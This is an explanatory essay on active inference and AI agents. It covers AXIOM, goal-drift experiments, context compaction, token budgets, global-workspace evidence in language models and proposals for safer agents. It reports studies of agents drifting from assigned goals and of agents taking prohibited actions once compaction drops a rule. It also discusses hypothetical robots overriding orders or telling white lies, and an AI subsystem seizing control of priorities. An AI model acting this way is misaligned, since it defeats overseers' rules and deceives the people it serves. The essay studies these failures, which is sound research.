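De Vries makes the case for active inference in robots, whose time and power are scarce and can change from moment to moment. He argues that such a robot should be able to accept a rougher answer when resources run low.

AXIOM had between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. However, AXIOM ran on a powerful graphics processor, not on a robot.

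AXIOM's planning was much slower, taking 534 milliseconds per step with 512 plans, whereas BBF doesn't plan. At these per-step speeds, 10,000 steps would take AXIOM about an hour and a half and BBF about 22 minutes. However, the paper's appendix reports about 30 minutes for both, and two and a half hours for DreamerV3.

The team also cut the number of plans from 512 to 64, which reduced planning time to 252 milliseconds with no significant loss of performance over three runs per setting. A robot could therefore consider fewer plans when its battery was low. That is encouraging for de Vries's argument, but any planner that samples its options can do the same, including the version of AXIOM that maximises reward. The agent's free energy also has no term for computing time, as the first section explained, so someone would have to add a rule for when the robot should consider fewer plans.

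### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

AXIOM receives a reward whenever it does something right. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston and colleagues consider an agent that knows how a game works but doesn't know which responses are correct. It sees three coloured balls, one at a time, and has to discover the rule that determines the right choice.

The agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each a simplified version of its full model. As evidence comes in, it can compare them quickly without relearning everything. It then looks for the observations that would best separate the remaining hypotheses, as a scientist does when choosing an experiment. For example, if two rules agree about every case except the one where the middle ball is red, checking the middle ball is more useful than repeating a case that both rules explain.

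The agent can see only one ball at a time, so it has to choose where to look. This limit affects the order in which it gathers evidence, but the agent tries to learn the rule because its score includes information gain.

Friston and colleagues say their main inspiration was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules players have to discover. They call their method only a partial solution, since their agent already has a model of the game and a list of possible rules.

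## Language-model agents: prediction, action and limited context

A language model learns about the world from text. In pre-training, the largest stage of its training, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The penalty is the surprise of the actual next token, which is higher when the model gave that token a lower probability. The model therefore learns by reducing prediction error, as an active inference agent does in perception.

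Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds: Large Language Models as Atypical Active Inference Agents*, argue that the resemblance extends to action. A model's output affects the world when people post it online, follow plans it contains, feed it into other software or pick up ideas from it. The model mostly lacks quick feedback of the kind a person gets from seeing their hand move as they move it. In 2023, the effects of earlier output could reach the training text only when developers trained a new generation of the model, about once a year.

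The comparison also suggests one reason models present falsehoods as fact. Kulveit and colleagues liken the training text to overheard conversations that keep switching between speakers, years and contexts. A fragment about a woman drawing her sword against heretics could come from a medieval chronicle, a fantasy novel or a video game. A listener who had only ever heard such fragments would find the fictional worlds as real as the actual one.

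### What closing the loop should do

Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close the gap between action and perception. A model's published output could end up in its successor's training text, developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from users' responses. They predicted that a tighter loop between action and perception would make models more agent-like and more self-aware.

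Their argument about self-awareness uses the example of a person who can see a building only through dozens of security cameras. The easiest way for this person to find themselves on the screens is to wave a hand. Filan suggested that the person could also look for the desk with the monitors. Kulveit agreed that there were other ways, but thought they were slower and less reliable.

Filan also objected that ordinary use already closes the loop, because each token a model produces becomes part of its input for the next one. Kulveit accepted that this closes the loop while the model is running, but compared it to having only short-term memory, because the results don't change what the model has learned. He guessed that a model whose pre-training contained no actions of its own would find it hard to learn about cause and effect later. He also expected that a long enough run might make a model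 better at agency and at understanding what it is.

That answer is reasonable about self-awareness, but the claim that prediction error alone would give a model a drive to change the world is harder to defend. Suppose characters in the training text order coffee 60 per cent of the time and tea 40 per cent. If the model's own stories keep these proportions and make up half of the next training set, its successor will learn the same proportions. If developers first fine-tune the model so that its characters order coffee 90 per cent of the time, coffee rises to 75 per cent in the next training set. The loop has then spread a bias that came from the fine-tuning. Kulveit similarly told Filan that pre-training provides no equivalent of fixed priors, though fine-tuning may provide one by fixing beliefs about what a helpful assistant would write.

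Orders would be easier to predict if everyone ordered coffee, since their average surprise would fall from 0.67 nats to zero. But pre-training doesn't reward the model for making everyone order coffee, because the text is already fixed when the error is calculated. Even continuous learning could treat each new response as fixed. Prediction error could produce such a drive only if training rewarded a model for making its future inputs more predictable.

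### Why reward confounds the test

Developers have since closed the loop differently, by training models with reinforcement learning on tasks where they act and see the results. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that language-model agents can now work on a single task for several hours without help. As predicted, models with a tighter loop are more agent-like. But Kulveit and colleagues expected this to result from prediction error "without intentional effort to make the models more agent-like", and developers have made that effort.

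The details of the training make it hard to separate the two explanations. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which the model attempts the same problem several times and an automatic checker scores each attempt. Each attempt's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the comparison, however badly it predicted the results of its actions. A learner that reduced prediction error could still have learned from those errors.

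Reward also confounds the prediction about self-awareness. An agent that keeps track of which files it has changed will finish more coding tasks, so reinforcement learning can favour this kind of self-knowledge directly. A fairer test would be to train two copies of a model only to predict, one on the results of its own actions and the other on an equal number of results from another agent's actions. If the first copy became better at recognising its own effects or began steering toward predictable results, that would support the theory. Training a third copy on reward would show how much reward adds.

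### Keeping a goal over a long run

A language-model agent usually gets its goal as text at the start of its context, which also holds the agent's earlier output and tool results. Every model has a maximum context length, but performance can decline well before the context reaches it. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there, and cites losses of 13.9 to 85 per cent from Du and colleagues (2025).

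We might therefore expect an agent to lose track of its goal as the context fills up. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions, called the system prompt, told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to change. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal when there was no such pressure, minus the share under pressure. If the share was 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score would be 0.2.

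When simply told their goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling them to pursue only that goal and ignore the other significantly reduced the drift in every case.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, though under pressure it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. The other models also tended to drift more by keeping old stocks than by buying unsuitable ones.

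To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. The models mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions can't explain most of the drift. When the researchers instead replaced the agent's past actions with random strings, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that the models were copying their earlier pattern of behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

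A model can copy in this way without forgetting anything. Suppose a model that remembers the whole run starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the fund manager in the text follows instructions rather than chasing profit. Both kinds of manager would buy profitable stocks during the temporary phase, but suppose an obedient one slips up 5 per cent of the time. Each profitable purchase is then slight evidence for the profit-chaser. After 16 purchases, the model is 81 per cent confident that the manager is obedient, and after 64 it is only 27 per cent confident. If it then acts as it expects the manager to act, the purchases in its context will make it drift, even though that context is large enough to hold the whole run.

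Later models did much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 30 steps under pressure. All the models showed almost no drift except GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Models that reason at length before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

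Taking over after a 32-step temporary goal was even harder, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that drift also depends on what a model already favours. Their agents completed 12 coding requests under a standing rule, while code comments contained arguments against it. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations at the start to breaking the rule in all ten runs by the ninth request. The model drifted little when the rule put security first. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the speed rule, so the effect varies between models. The number of arguments also grew with the context, so it is difficult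 to separate the effect of context length from that of persuasion.

None of these experiments shows a limit creating a goal. The agents drifted toward a goal the researchers had supplied or toward values from earlier training. Arike and colleagues designed the temporary phase partly to look for early signs that an agent might adopt a means as a permanent end, which would be closer to forming a new goal. But the test with the repeated token gives little reason to think a shortage of context caused the drift they found.

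### What a summary leaves out

When a run outgrows the context, the agent has to discard some information. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex use a language model to summarise the history as they approach the limit, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). The agent then continues from the summary. This process is called context compaction.

Compaction can make an agent more single-minded. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, agents had to write a program. They were not allowed to copy an existing version, use the internet or build on the original code. The goal and the agent's progress survived compaction because the agent could reread its files, but these three rules were only in the context. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

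The figures imply that each compaction after the first removes only about 7 per cent of the remaining rules, so a rule that gets into the first summary has a good chance of staying. If every compaction removed a third of the remaining rules, almost none would be left after ten rounds.

*Governance Decay* (2026) suggests that the losses occur because a standing rule is old and not part of the current subtask, so a summary written to keep the task moving is likely to omit it. In the paper's tests, agents that reliably refused a prohibited action while the rule was in their context took that action once the rule was no longer there.

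This is one of the better examples of a limit that determines which of its existing aims an agent acts on. The driver who ignores the radio gives up whatever matters least, but a summary may drop a very important rule. The driver can also listen again once the road is clear, whereas giving the agent a larger context later will not restore a dropped rule, so someone has to supply it again.

The timing of compaction is often just as crude. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), some systems wait until the context is nearly full, by which time old mistakes have been affecting the agent for many steps, while others compact at fixed intervals and may interrupt a subtask. *RECAP* (2026) instead trains the agent to write better summaries, rewarding those after which it behaves most as it would have with the full context. This should preserve details that affect the next actions,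 but it may be less reliable at preserving a rule against cheating, which does not affect behaviour until the agent has an opportunity to cheat.

### Planning with 12,000 tokens

An agent can also run short of tokens. In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) limited coding agents to 12,000 tokens per task, counting each new piece of text once. Each of the 40 tasks included a written description of a software problem, called an issue. For each way of working, two models attempted every task three times, for a total of 240 runs.

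Some agents started work on the issue directly. Others first had a planning stage where they could read the code but not change it, and only some of them could see the issue during it. Every agent that reached the editing stage saw the issue.

| Way of working | Reached editing stage, 12,000 tokens | Solved, 12,000 tokens | Solved, 24,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 240 | 133 of 240 | 127 of 240 |
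| Planning without the issue | 216 | 70 of 240 | Not tested |
| Planning with the issue | 173 | 109 of 239 | 198 of 240 |

With a budget of 12,000 tokens, planning without seeing the issue was a poor use of tokens. Showing the planner the issue raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points. Without it, the planner could learn a lot about the code, but much of that was irrelevant to the problem. An agent that valued information gain about the code for its own sake could make the same mistake.

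Informed planning still solved fewer tasks than direct execution at this ceiling, although the 95 per cent interval for the difference extends to about zero. This may be because more than a quarter of the informed planners never reached the editing stage (middle column). They had probably used too many tokens on planning. Those that did reach it solved about 63 per cent of their tasks, compared with 55 per cent for direct execution, though their tasks may also have been easier. With 24,000 tokens, informed planning was ahead by almost 30 percentage points. As with the cue in the maze, gathering information was worthwhile only if it was relevant and the agent could still act on it.

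The choice of tasks favoured direct execution, because Zhang and colleagues selected only tasks that one of the models had already solved at least once by working directly with 12,000 tokens. This may exaggerate the disadvantage of planning at the lower ceiling, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of planning in the same way. The researchers also class the results in the table as supporting evidence, because one missing outcome meant the experiment failed their test of completeness.

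A separate pair of experiments, which met that standard, shows that the same token budget can constrain one way of working much more than another. Direct execution solved 143 of 240 tasks with either budget and usually left tokens unused. Planning without the issue, this time with a wider set of tools, improved from 87 to 123 tasks solved when the budget doubled, and the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 46.2 to 0.8 per cent.

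The agents didn't become more focused when tokens were scarce. Their designers had fixed the order of the stages, so an agent with only 12,000 tokens couldn't skip planning to save them. To test whether scarcity produces focus, an experimenter would have to let the agent choose how much to plan and then vary the token limit.

### Acting only when the information is worth the cost

Wang and colleagues propose a way for an agent to make that kind of choice. A small, cheap predictor, which they call System-1, estimates the value of a possible action before a large and expensive model, System-2, carries it out. The action could be a tool call, another step of reasoning or a question to the user. When the value is information, the score is

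net value = expected information gain − λ × cost

where λ is the price of a unit of cost. Suppose a coding agent expects a quick test to provide 0.6 nats of information about a bug, and a full search of the code to provide 0.9 nats but take four times as long. If the test takes one unit of time and λ is 0.05, the search is better, with a net value of 0.7 compared with 0.55. At λ = 0.2 the test is better, by 0.4 to 0.1. Above 0.6, neither is worth doing.

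The potential savings depend on what share of actions are useless. If only 20 per cent are useful and checking an action takes 5 per cent of the resources needed to carry it out, a perfect predictor would reduce total resource use to 25 per cent of what carrying out every action would require. The outcomes of the actions that System-2 carries out then help to train System-1. But if System-1 wrongly rejects an action, nobody finds out what it would have achieved, so the system must occasionally carry out rejected actions to check those predictions.

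The score resembles expected free energy, and Wang and colleagues prove that the two rank actions identically if the agent has no preference among outcomes and cost is counted separately. The preference term is then the same for every action, so expected free energy ranks actions by information gain alone. They describe this link as "a correspondence, not a foundational derivation" and do not claim that it is new.

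That caution is appropriate because the match is exact only for an agent with no preferences about outcomes. If the agent prefers some outcomes, the rankings can differ. The penalty for resource use, which mostly determines when the agent stops, is also an addition to active inference. Wang and colleagues allow designers to replace information gain with other measures, such as how much an action should improve a later decision. For the planner that couldn't see the issue, a gate based on information about the code might have approved the same irrelevant reading. To measure whether the reading would improve a later decision, the gate would have needed information about the task.

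The case for using the gate while an agent is working is still theoretical. Its main premises are that only a small share of the extra computation is useful and that a predictor that uses little compute can identify that share. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured either premise in working agents. They also warn that a change in the agent's answer is not necessarily an improvement.

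Long sequences of actions are another difficulty. An agent that operates a computer may need a dozen clicks to reach the right screen, none of which is informative by itself. A gate that scored each click separately would reject the first one, so the agent would never reach the screen, like the rats that got stuck because they planned too few moves ahead. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring the whole sequence instead, which requires the lightweight predictor to forecast more steps.

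## Several goals competing for one shared workspace

The foraging agent had three needs but only one planner, which compared every option before the agent moved. A mind could instead consist of many processes, each with its own goal, that share a channel with limited capacity. That limit would determine which process influences behaviour, and the agent might look single-minded only because its other goals can't get through the channel.

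Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes such a channel. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes, such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping balance, which run in parallel and largely in isolation. A shared workspace selects one piece of information at a time and broadcasts it to all of them. Someone who smells smoke can mention it, remember it and decide to leave, because the processes for speech, memory and planning all receive the same information.

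In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise the evidence for their version of global workspace theory, developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. People absorbed in one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit, and attending to one thing can delay the perception of another by hundreds of milliseconds. Entry into the workspace also seems to be all-or-nothing. About a quarter of a second after a visible stimulus appears, brain activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself, in a process called ignition. If the stimulus is too faint to notice, the activity dies away. A stimulus at the threshold produces one result or the other, with little in between.

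The serial limit applies only to broadcasting. Face recognition can continue while something else occupies the workspace, but the person can't report or reason about the result until it enters the workspace.

### Three drives and one slot

Suppose an animal's hunger, thirst and tiredness start with urgencies of 5, 4 and 2, and only one of these drives can occupy the workspace at a time. At each step, the drive in the workspace controls behaviour and its urgency falls by 3, though never below zero, while the other two rise by 1. If the most urgent drive always enters the workspace, the animal eats, drinks and rests in turn, changing activity at every step. Ignition suggests that whatever enters the workspace tends to stay there. If a rival's urgency must exceed the current drive's by more than 3 to replace it, the animal eats for two steps, drinks for two and then rests for two.

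This animal always has three goals but acts as if it had only one at a time. If food, water and shelter were in different places, it would have to visit them in turn even if its workspace could hold all three goals. The workspace's limit matters more when one place can satisfy several drives. Suppose the nearest food is 4 steps away, the nearest water is 5 steps beyond it, and the nearest shelter is 3 steps beyond that. In another direction, a spot 6 steps away has all three. An animal that considers only its hunger goes to the nearest food and walks 12 steps before it has satisfied every drive, while one that considers all three drives walks 6.

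Even so, a slot that holds only one content at a time can hold a single plan that serves several goals, such as "go to the spot with everything". If some process puts that plan together before the competition starts, it can win the slot and serve all three drives. The limit makes the animal pursue one drive at a time only if the drives have to compete separately.

### Taking turns at a narrow channel

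Kaj Sotala, who writes about the mind as a collection of subagents (parts with their own perspectives or aims), applies a similar idea to memory. He cites a neuroscience hypothesis that unfamiliar decisions take time because the relevant memories are in physically separate networks, which have to take turns using the few connections to the neurons that accumulate evidence for each option.

Sotala argues that a large mind would do better to avoid this queue by working in parallel, because physical limits restrict how many memories it can bring together in one place. Suppose a decision depends on 1,000 memories and the shared channel carries 20 per second. Sending them all through it takes 50 seconds. If 50 specialists instead handle 20 memories each, over channels of the same speed, they finish in one second. They then need another 2.5 seconds to report one conclusion each through the shared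 channel to the centre, which doesn't receive the details behind those conclusions.

But parallel work doesn't require parallel goals. One respondent to Sotala gave the example of a person using AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The person is a single agent with a tool. Similarly, one planner could hold all of a mind's goals and give its specialists tasks too small to need long-term plans. The respondent conceded that this might be less efficient, but suggested that such a mind might pursue a stable goal more consistently.

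If the parts do have their own aims, the mind also needs a way to allocate priority among them. Sotala imagines an AI whose allocation system gives most priority to a subsystem that works on nanotechnology, which keeps refining theoretical details long after they have stopped serving the AI's wider goals. The AI stays highly focused on this work unless the other subsystems can change the allocation, but being able to change it gives each subsystem an incentive to take control of the allocation and keep it.

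Sotala attributes some inner conflict to causes other than limited capacity. For example, if other people punish a trait, a person may suppress it around others but still express it when they can get away with it. More bandwidth wouldn't remove that conflict. He also notes that people and organisations largely manage to act as if they had unified goals, despite their internal disagreements.

### Kulveit's competing predictions

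In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit (2018) gives his best guess that many motivations come from subagents inside a predictive brain. Each subagent is a subprogram that works much like the fixed prediction of a normal body temperature. One might track hunger and another social status. Some may have enough computing power to model their rivals, and so compete strategically.

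Kulveit thinks a utility function, which ranks outcomes consistently, probably describes the separate subagents better than it describes the whole person. A person's behaviour looks more consistent when one subagent is in control or when the subagents manage to bargain. He contrasts trading shares for money with choices between money, free time and friendship, where many people accept very different rates of exchange in different situations. Suppose someone pays 30 dollars for a taxi to save an hour, then spends an hour travelling between shops to save 10 dollars. They end up with 20 dollars less and no extra time.

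On this account, people are more consistent in narrow situations because fewer subagents are involved. This explanation doesn't require information to be scarce. Kulveit also asks what would happen if such a mind had more computing power, since its subagents might not benefit equally. Loosening a limit could therefore change which goals win, even if every subagent kept its original aim.

When readers questioned the sketch, Kulveit gave a credence of 0.95 to the predictive account of perception, 0.6 to active inference as a basic design mechanism, and 0.8 to the hypothesis connecting active inference to subagents. He was most confident, at 0.99, that limits on computation are a key ingredient. He also acknowledged that a purist might describe the subagents as just competing predictive models.

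One critic in the comments agreed that people have conflicting parts, but didn't see why this followed from active inference. The versions that match expected-utility planning predict nothing special about human conflict. To test the bolder version, in which animals act to confirm their predictions, the critic suggested giving an animal false feedback that it was doing worse at a task than it was, and then correcting the feedback. If the animal's performance briefly fell to the level it had expected, it might be reducing prediction error even though this meant less reward. But it might also be making less effort because it had learned that it was already doing well, so the result would be hard to interpret.

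### Ngo's markets, auctions and votes

AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses conflict between goals in his essay "Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency" (March 2025). By "scale-free" he means applying at many levels, from the parts of one mind to whole societies. He accepts the idea from active inference that a goal is a belief too rigid to revise, but objects that active inference doesn't explain how several such goals interact strategically. Game theory describes how separate utility maximisers compete and bargain, and Ngo knows of no equivalent for goals inside a single active inference agent.

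He considers this a serious gap because the biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal. A goal that can learn from experience will therefore tend to develop ways of avoiding or winning conflicts. The foraging agent's needs can't do this, because a fixed rule measures how urgent each need is and no need can inflate that measurement.

Ngo's alternative, which he calls coalitional agency, treats an agent as a coalition of parts. The parts would use markets to make predictions, auctions to choose actions and votes to settle on shared values.

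A market works well for predictions because they can be combined. If one part of the agent gives rain a probability of 0.9 and an equally influential part gives it 0.5, the agent can use 0.7 instead of choosing between them. The part that predicts better can gain influence over time.

Plans for the body usually can't be blended in this way. If the path to food goes left of a tree and the path to water goes right, the average of the two leads into the tree. One plan has to control the whole body, often until it is complete, and an auction can decide which one.

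Suppose the three drives have budgets of points, and control of the next trip is worth 6 points to hunger, 4 to thirst and 1 to tiredness. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and spends the amount of the second-highest bid. If each drive bids what control is worth to it, hunger wins and spends 4 points. This rule discourages exaggeration, at least within a single auction. If control were worth only 3 points to hunger, hunger could still win by bidding 6, but it would spend 4 points and have a net loss of 1.

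If the drives can make joint bids, an auction can also find compromises. A trip to the spot with food, water and shelter might be worth 5 points to hunger, 4 to thirst and 1 to tiredness. Together they can bid 10, which beats hunger's bid of 6 for a trip to the nearest food. But a drive that keeps winning may run out of points, and a neglected one may never have enough to win. Voting could reduce this problem by giving each drive a vote that doesn't depend on how many points it has.

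The agent would need the auction even if every drive had unlimited information, because it would still have only one body. A single-minded trip to the water may therefore be no evidence of a limit on attention. Ngo's proposal could eventually help active inference explain how goals interact, but it is a sketch, with no working agent to compare with a reinforcement learner.

One reply argued that a simple scale-free theory is almost certain to leave out things we care about. A theory based on selection and the resources that computing uses might explain why ants in a colony cooperate, since selection acts on the colony as a whole, but it wouldn't explain how millions of people build a country that starts a space programme.

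In a later discussion, Ngo applied his approach to a puzzle in decision theory, where an agent chooses between 5 and 10 dollars but can reason its way into taking the 5. He imagines one subagent evaluating the 5 and another evaluating the 10. Whether the whole agent chooses correctly then depends on how the two reason about each other. He hopes a scale-free theory could specify the right relationship between them. He also said he was focusing on extending existing mathematical frameworks, including active inference.

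### A workspace inside a language model

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have looked for something like a global workspace in language models, whose designers did not build one in. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), they search for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

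At each layer of the network and each position in the text, a long list of numbers carries what the model has worked out so far. A method called the Jacobian lens calculates how a small change to this list would affect what the model says at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. For each token in the vocabulary, this gives a direction that generally makes the model more disposed to say it. The J-space consists of the states that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

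They then tested whether the model uses these concepts. When it was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, such swaps succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The same content could also serve several processes, as the theory requires. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Such swaps were less reliable in general, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked well for countries but never for numbers at normal strength.

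Some processing bypassed the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of Anthropic's method on an open model. Like the original paper, it leaves open whether a language model has subjective experience.

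### How limited the workspace is

About 25 directions were typically active at once in the layers where the J-space works like a workspace, and they accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. Dehaene and Naccache point out that most estimates of human working memory are much lower, at three or four items. They suggest that 25 may be an overcount, because several tokens can describe different aspects of the same idea.

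Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read appeared in the J-space at a time across all the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few words, including words it hadn't reached yet. The model seemed to be holding one idea, such as "animals", rather than 80 separate words. When the list switched from animals to colours, the colours quickly displaced the animals.

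The researchers also looked for ignition by feeding the model a blend of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the model's activity mostly settled on one country or the other. This resembles the all-or-nothing entry into the workspace in the human theory, although the network passes information forward through its layers and lacks the feedback loops that sustain ignition in the brain.

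The best evidence about competition comes from asking the model to do two silent tasks while copying a sentence. It could think about citrus fruits and farm animals together with little interference. At positions where one concept appeared, the other also appeared 46 per cent of the time, close to the 53 per cent found when each instruction was given separately. When the second task was to work out 3² − 2, the overlap was only 9 per cent, compared with 29 per cent when the instructions were given separately. The fruit and the answer tended to appear at different positions in the sentence, much as Sotala's memory networks take turns. The answer appeared prominently somewhere in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when arithmetic was the only silent task.

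This is good evidence that the workspace has limited capacity, but not that it can hold only one content at a time. Dehaene and Naccache, who had asked for a test of this kind, call the loss of performance moderate and say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. A transformer can also use what it computed earlier in the text, so content that leaves the workspace is often still available.

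None of these tests gives the model several lasting drives. In the closest one, the model learned that its last action had made it either happy or sad, then had to choose whether to repeat that action or switch. The instructions mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present in the J-space, and replacing it with the other reversed the model's choice. The workspace therefore held one plan, but the model may have had only one goal.

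Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest contents at each position, except for words the model was about to say. With the most severe removal, the model's accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text. It tended to continue ordinary passages with generic text that missed the specific context. In this state, the model was more like the coffee drinker who falls back on a habit than the driver who concentrates on the road.

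But removing the strongest contents is a poor way to imitate a smaller workspace, because a smaller workspace would presumably lose its weakest contents first. A fairer test would keep only the strongest one or two contents and give the model two goals that sometimes conflict, as in the experiments on goal drift. If the model neglected one goal, then pursued both again once the researchers restored the other contents, that would be evidence that a narrow workspace can select among goals.

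## Proposals to make AI agents safer with active inference

Some researchers think active inference could make AI agents safer than reinforcement learning does. Active inference agents represent their beliefs and preferences separately, so people might be able to inspect them, and the agents have a reason to reduce their uncertainty before taking a risk. The proposals so far are mostly designs and mathematical sketches, with few experiments.

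### Beliefs and preferences in plain language

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes building agents around a large language model. Active inference agents usually store their generative model and preferences as tables of numbers, but these agents would store them as sentences. For a puzzle made of coloured grids, one sentence might describe what rotating a pattern does, and another might express a preference for simple solutions that pass every test.

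The language model also replaces the arithmetic with reasoning in words. It compares plans by what it would learn from each and how well the likely results fit its preferences. It then compares them again in terms of risk and ambiguity, and continues until the two comparisons agree. But the underlying formulas are equivalent, so this checks only whether the model is consistent, and it could make the same mistake in both comparisons.

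Many such agents form a hierarchy. People set the preferences at the top, and each agent passes more specific preferences to the agents below it and reports unexpected results back up. Wen claims that people could read and correct the agents' beliefs, and that a low-level error couldn't spread without approval from above. The agents should also learn to stop working on a problem that uses too many resources, for example by postponing a puzzle after 15 minutes and a million tokens.

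Free energy doesn't provide that stopping rule. Its complexity term doesn't measure effort, as the first section explained, although Wen treats it as the computing budget an agent has used.

The safety constraints are supposed to be immutable, but context compaction could remove them because they are part of the agents' prompts. A high-level agent can also create new agents with different preferences when progress stalls.

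Wen describes the work as conceptual and its predictions as hypothetical, and reports no tests. The planned experiments would use grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to measure whether agents accept correction during a task, whether their preferences drift and how readable their reasoning is.

### Limiting another person's surprise

In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent should learn people's models of the world, including their preferences, and then act to fulfil those preferences. They define harm to a person as −ln P(d), the surprise from the first section, where d is the data the person has. By this definition, the tea drinker who saw no steam suffered 1.31 nats of harm. Seeing steam would have reduced this to 0.31 nats, so a helpful robot would make fresh tea.

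The definition works there because the person both expected and wanted hot tea. Suppose someone with chronic pain has learned to expect it on 90 per cent of days. Their surprise is 0.11 nats on a painful day and 2.30 on a day without pain, so a robot that minimised their surprise would keep them in pain. Making P represent what the person wants, rather than what they forecast, would fix the example, but the robot would then have to tell wishes and expectations apart, and the proposal relies on treating them as the same.

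To show how ethical rules might fit into this framework, Da Costa and colleagues sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to allow harm through inaction. They start with expected free energy and discard every external variable except the person's harm, h:

G = KL[q(h|π) || p\*(h)] + (the average of H[p(o|h)] under q)

The robot therefore tries to bring its forecast of harm close to a preferred distribution, which could fall exponentially as harm rises. It also tries to get clear evidence about how the person is doing. When several people are involved, it could multiply the preferred distributions for each person. If these are exponential, its preferences depend only on total harm, so 10 nats of harm to one person counts the same as one nat to each of ten people. The paper treats the choice of distribution as an ethical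 question for society.

Asimov's other laws require a robot to obey orders and protect itself, unless this conflicts with a higher law. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn both laws from the First Law, because disobeying people surprises them and a broken robot can't prevent harm. But the robot might also override an order, or tell a white lie, if it expected the person to be better off. Da Costa and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the robot's power to intervene until it understands people's interests at a superhuman level. They say that nobody can yet implement these laws beyond toy examples.

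They also claim that the risk term makes agents cautious. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* makes a similar claim and gives robot-assisted surgery as an application. But how cautious the agents are depends on the numbers. Suppose a surgical robot's preferences are 0.7 for a full recovery, 0.3 for a partial recovery and one in a million for death. One operation always leads to a partial recovery, and a second leads to a full recovery 99 per cent of the time and death 1 per cent of the time. If the robot can see the outcomes clearly, the first scores 1.20 and the second 0.44. Lower is better, so the robot chooses the second, which kills one patient in a hundred. It would choose the first only if the designer set the preference for death below about 10⁻³⁹.

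*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each agent weights its partner's payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ.

Pairs of agents that learned to predict their partners but had λ = 0 never cooperated. Pairs with the same ability but λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. Being able to predict others therefore isn't enough to make an agent treat them well.

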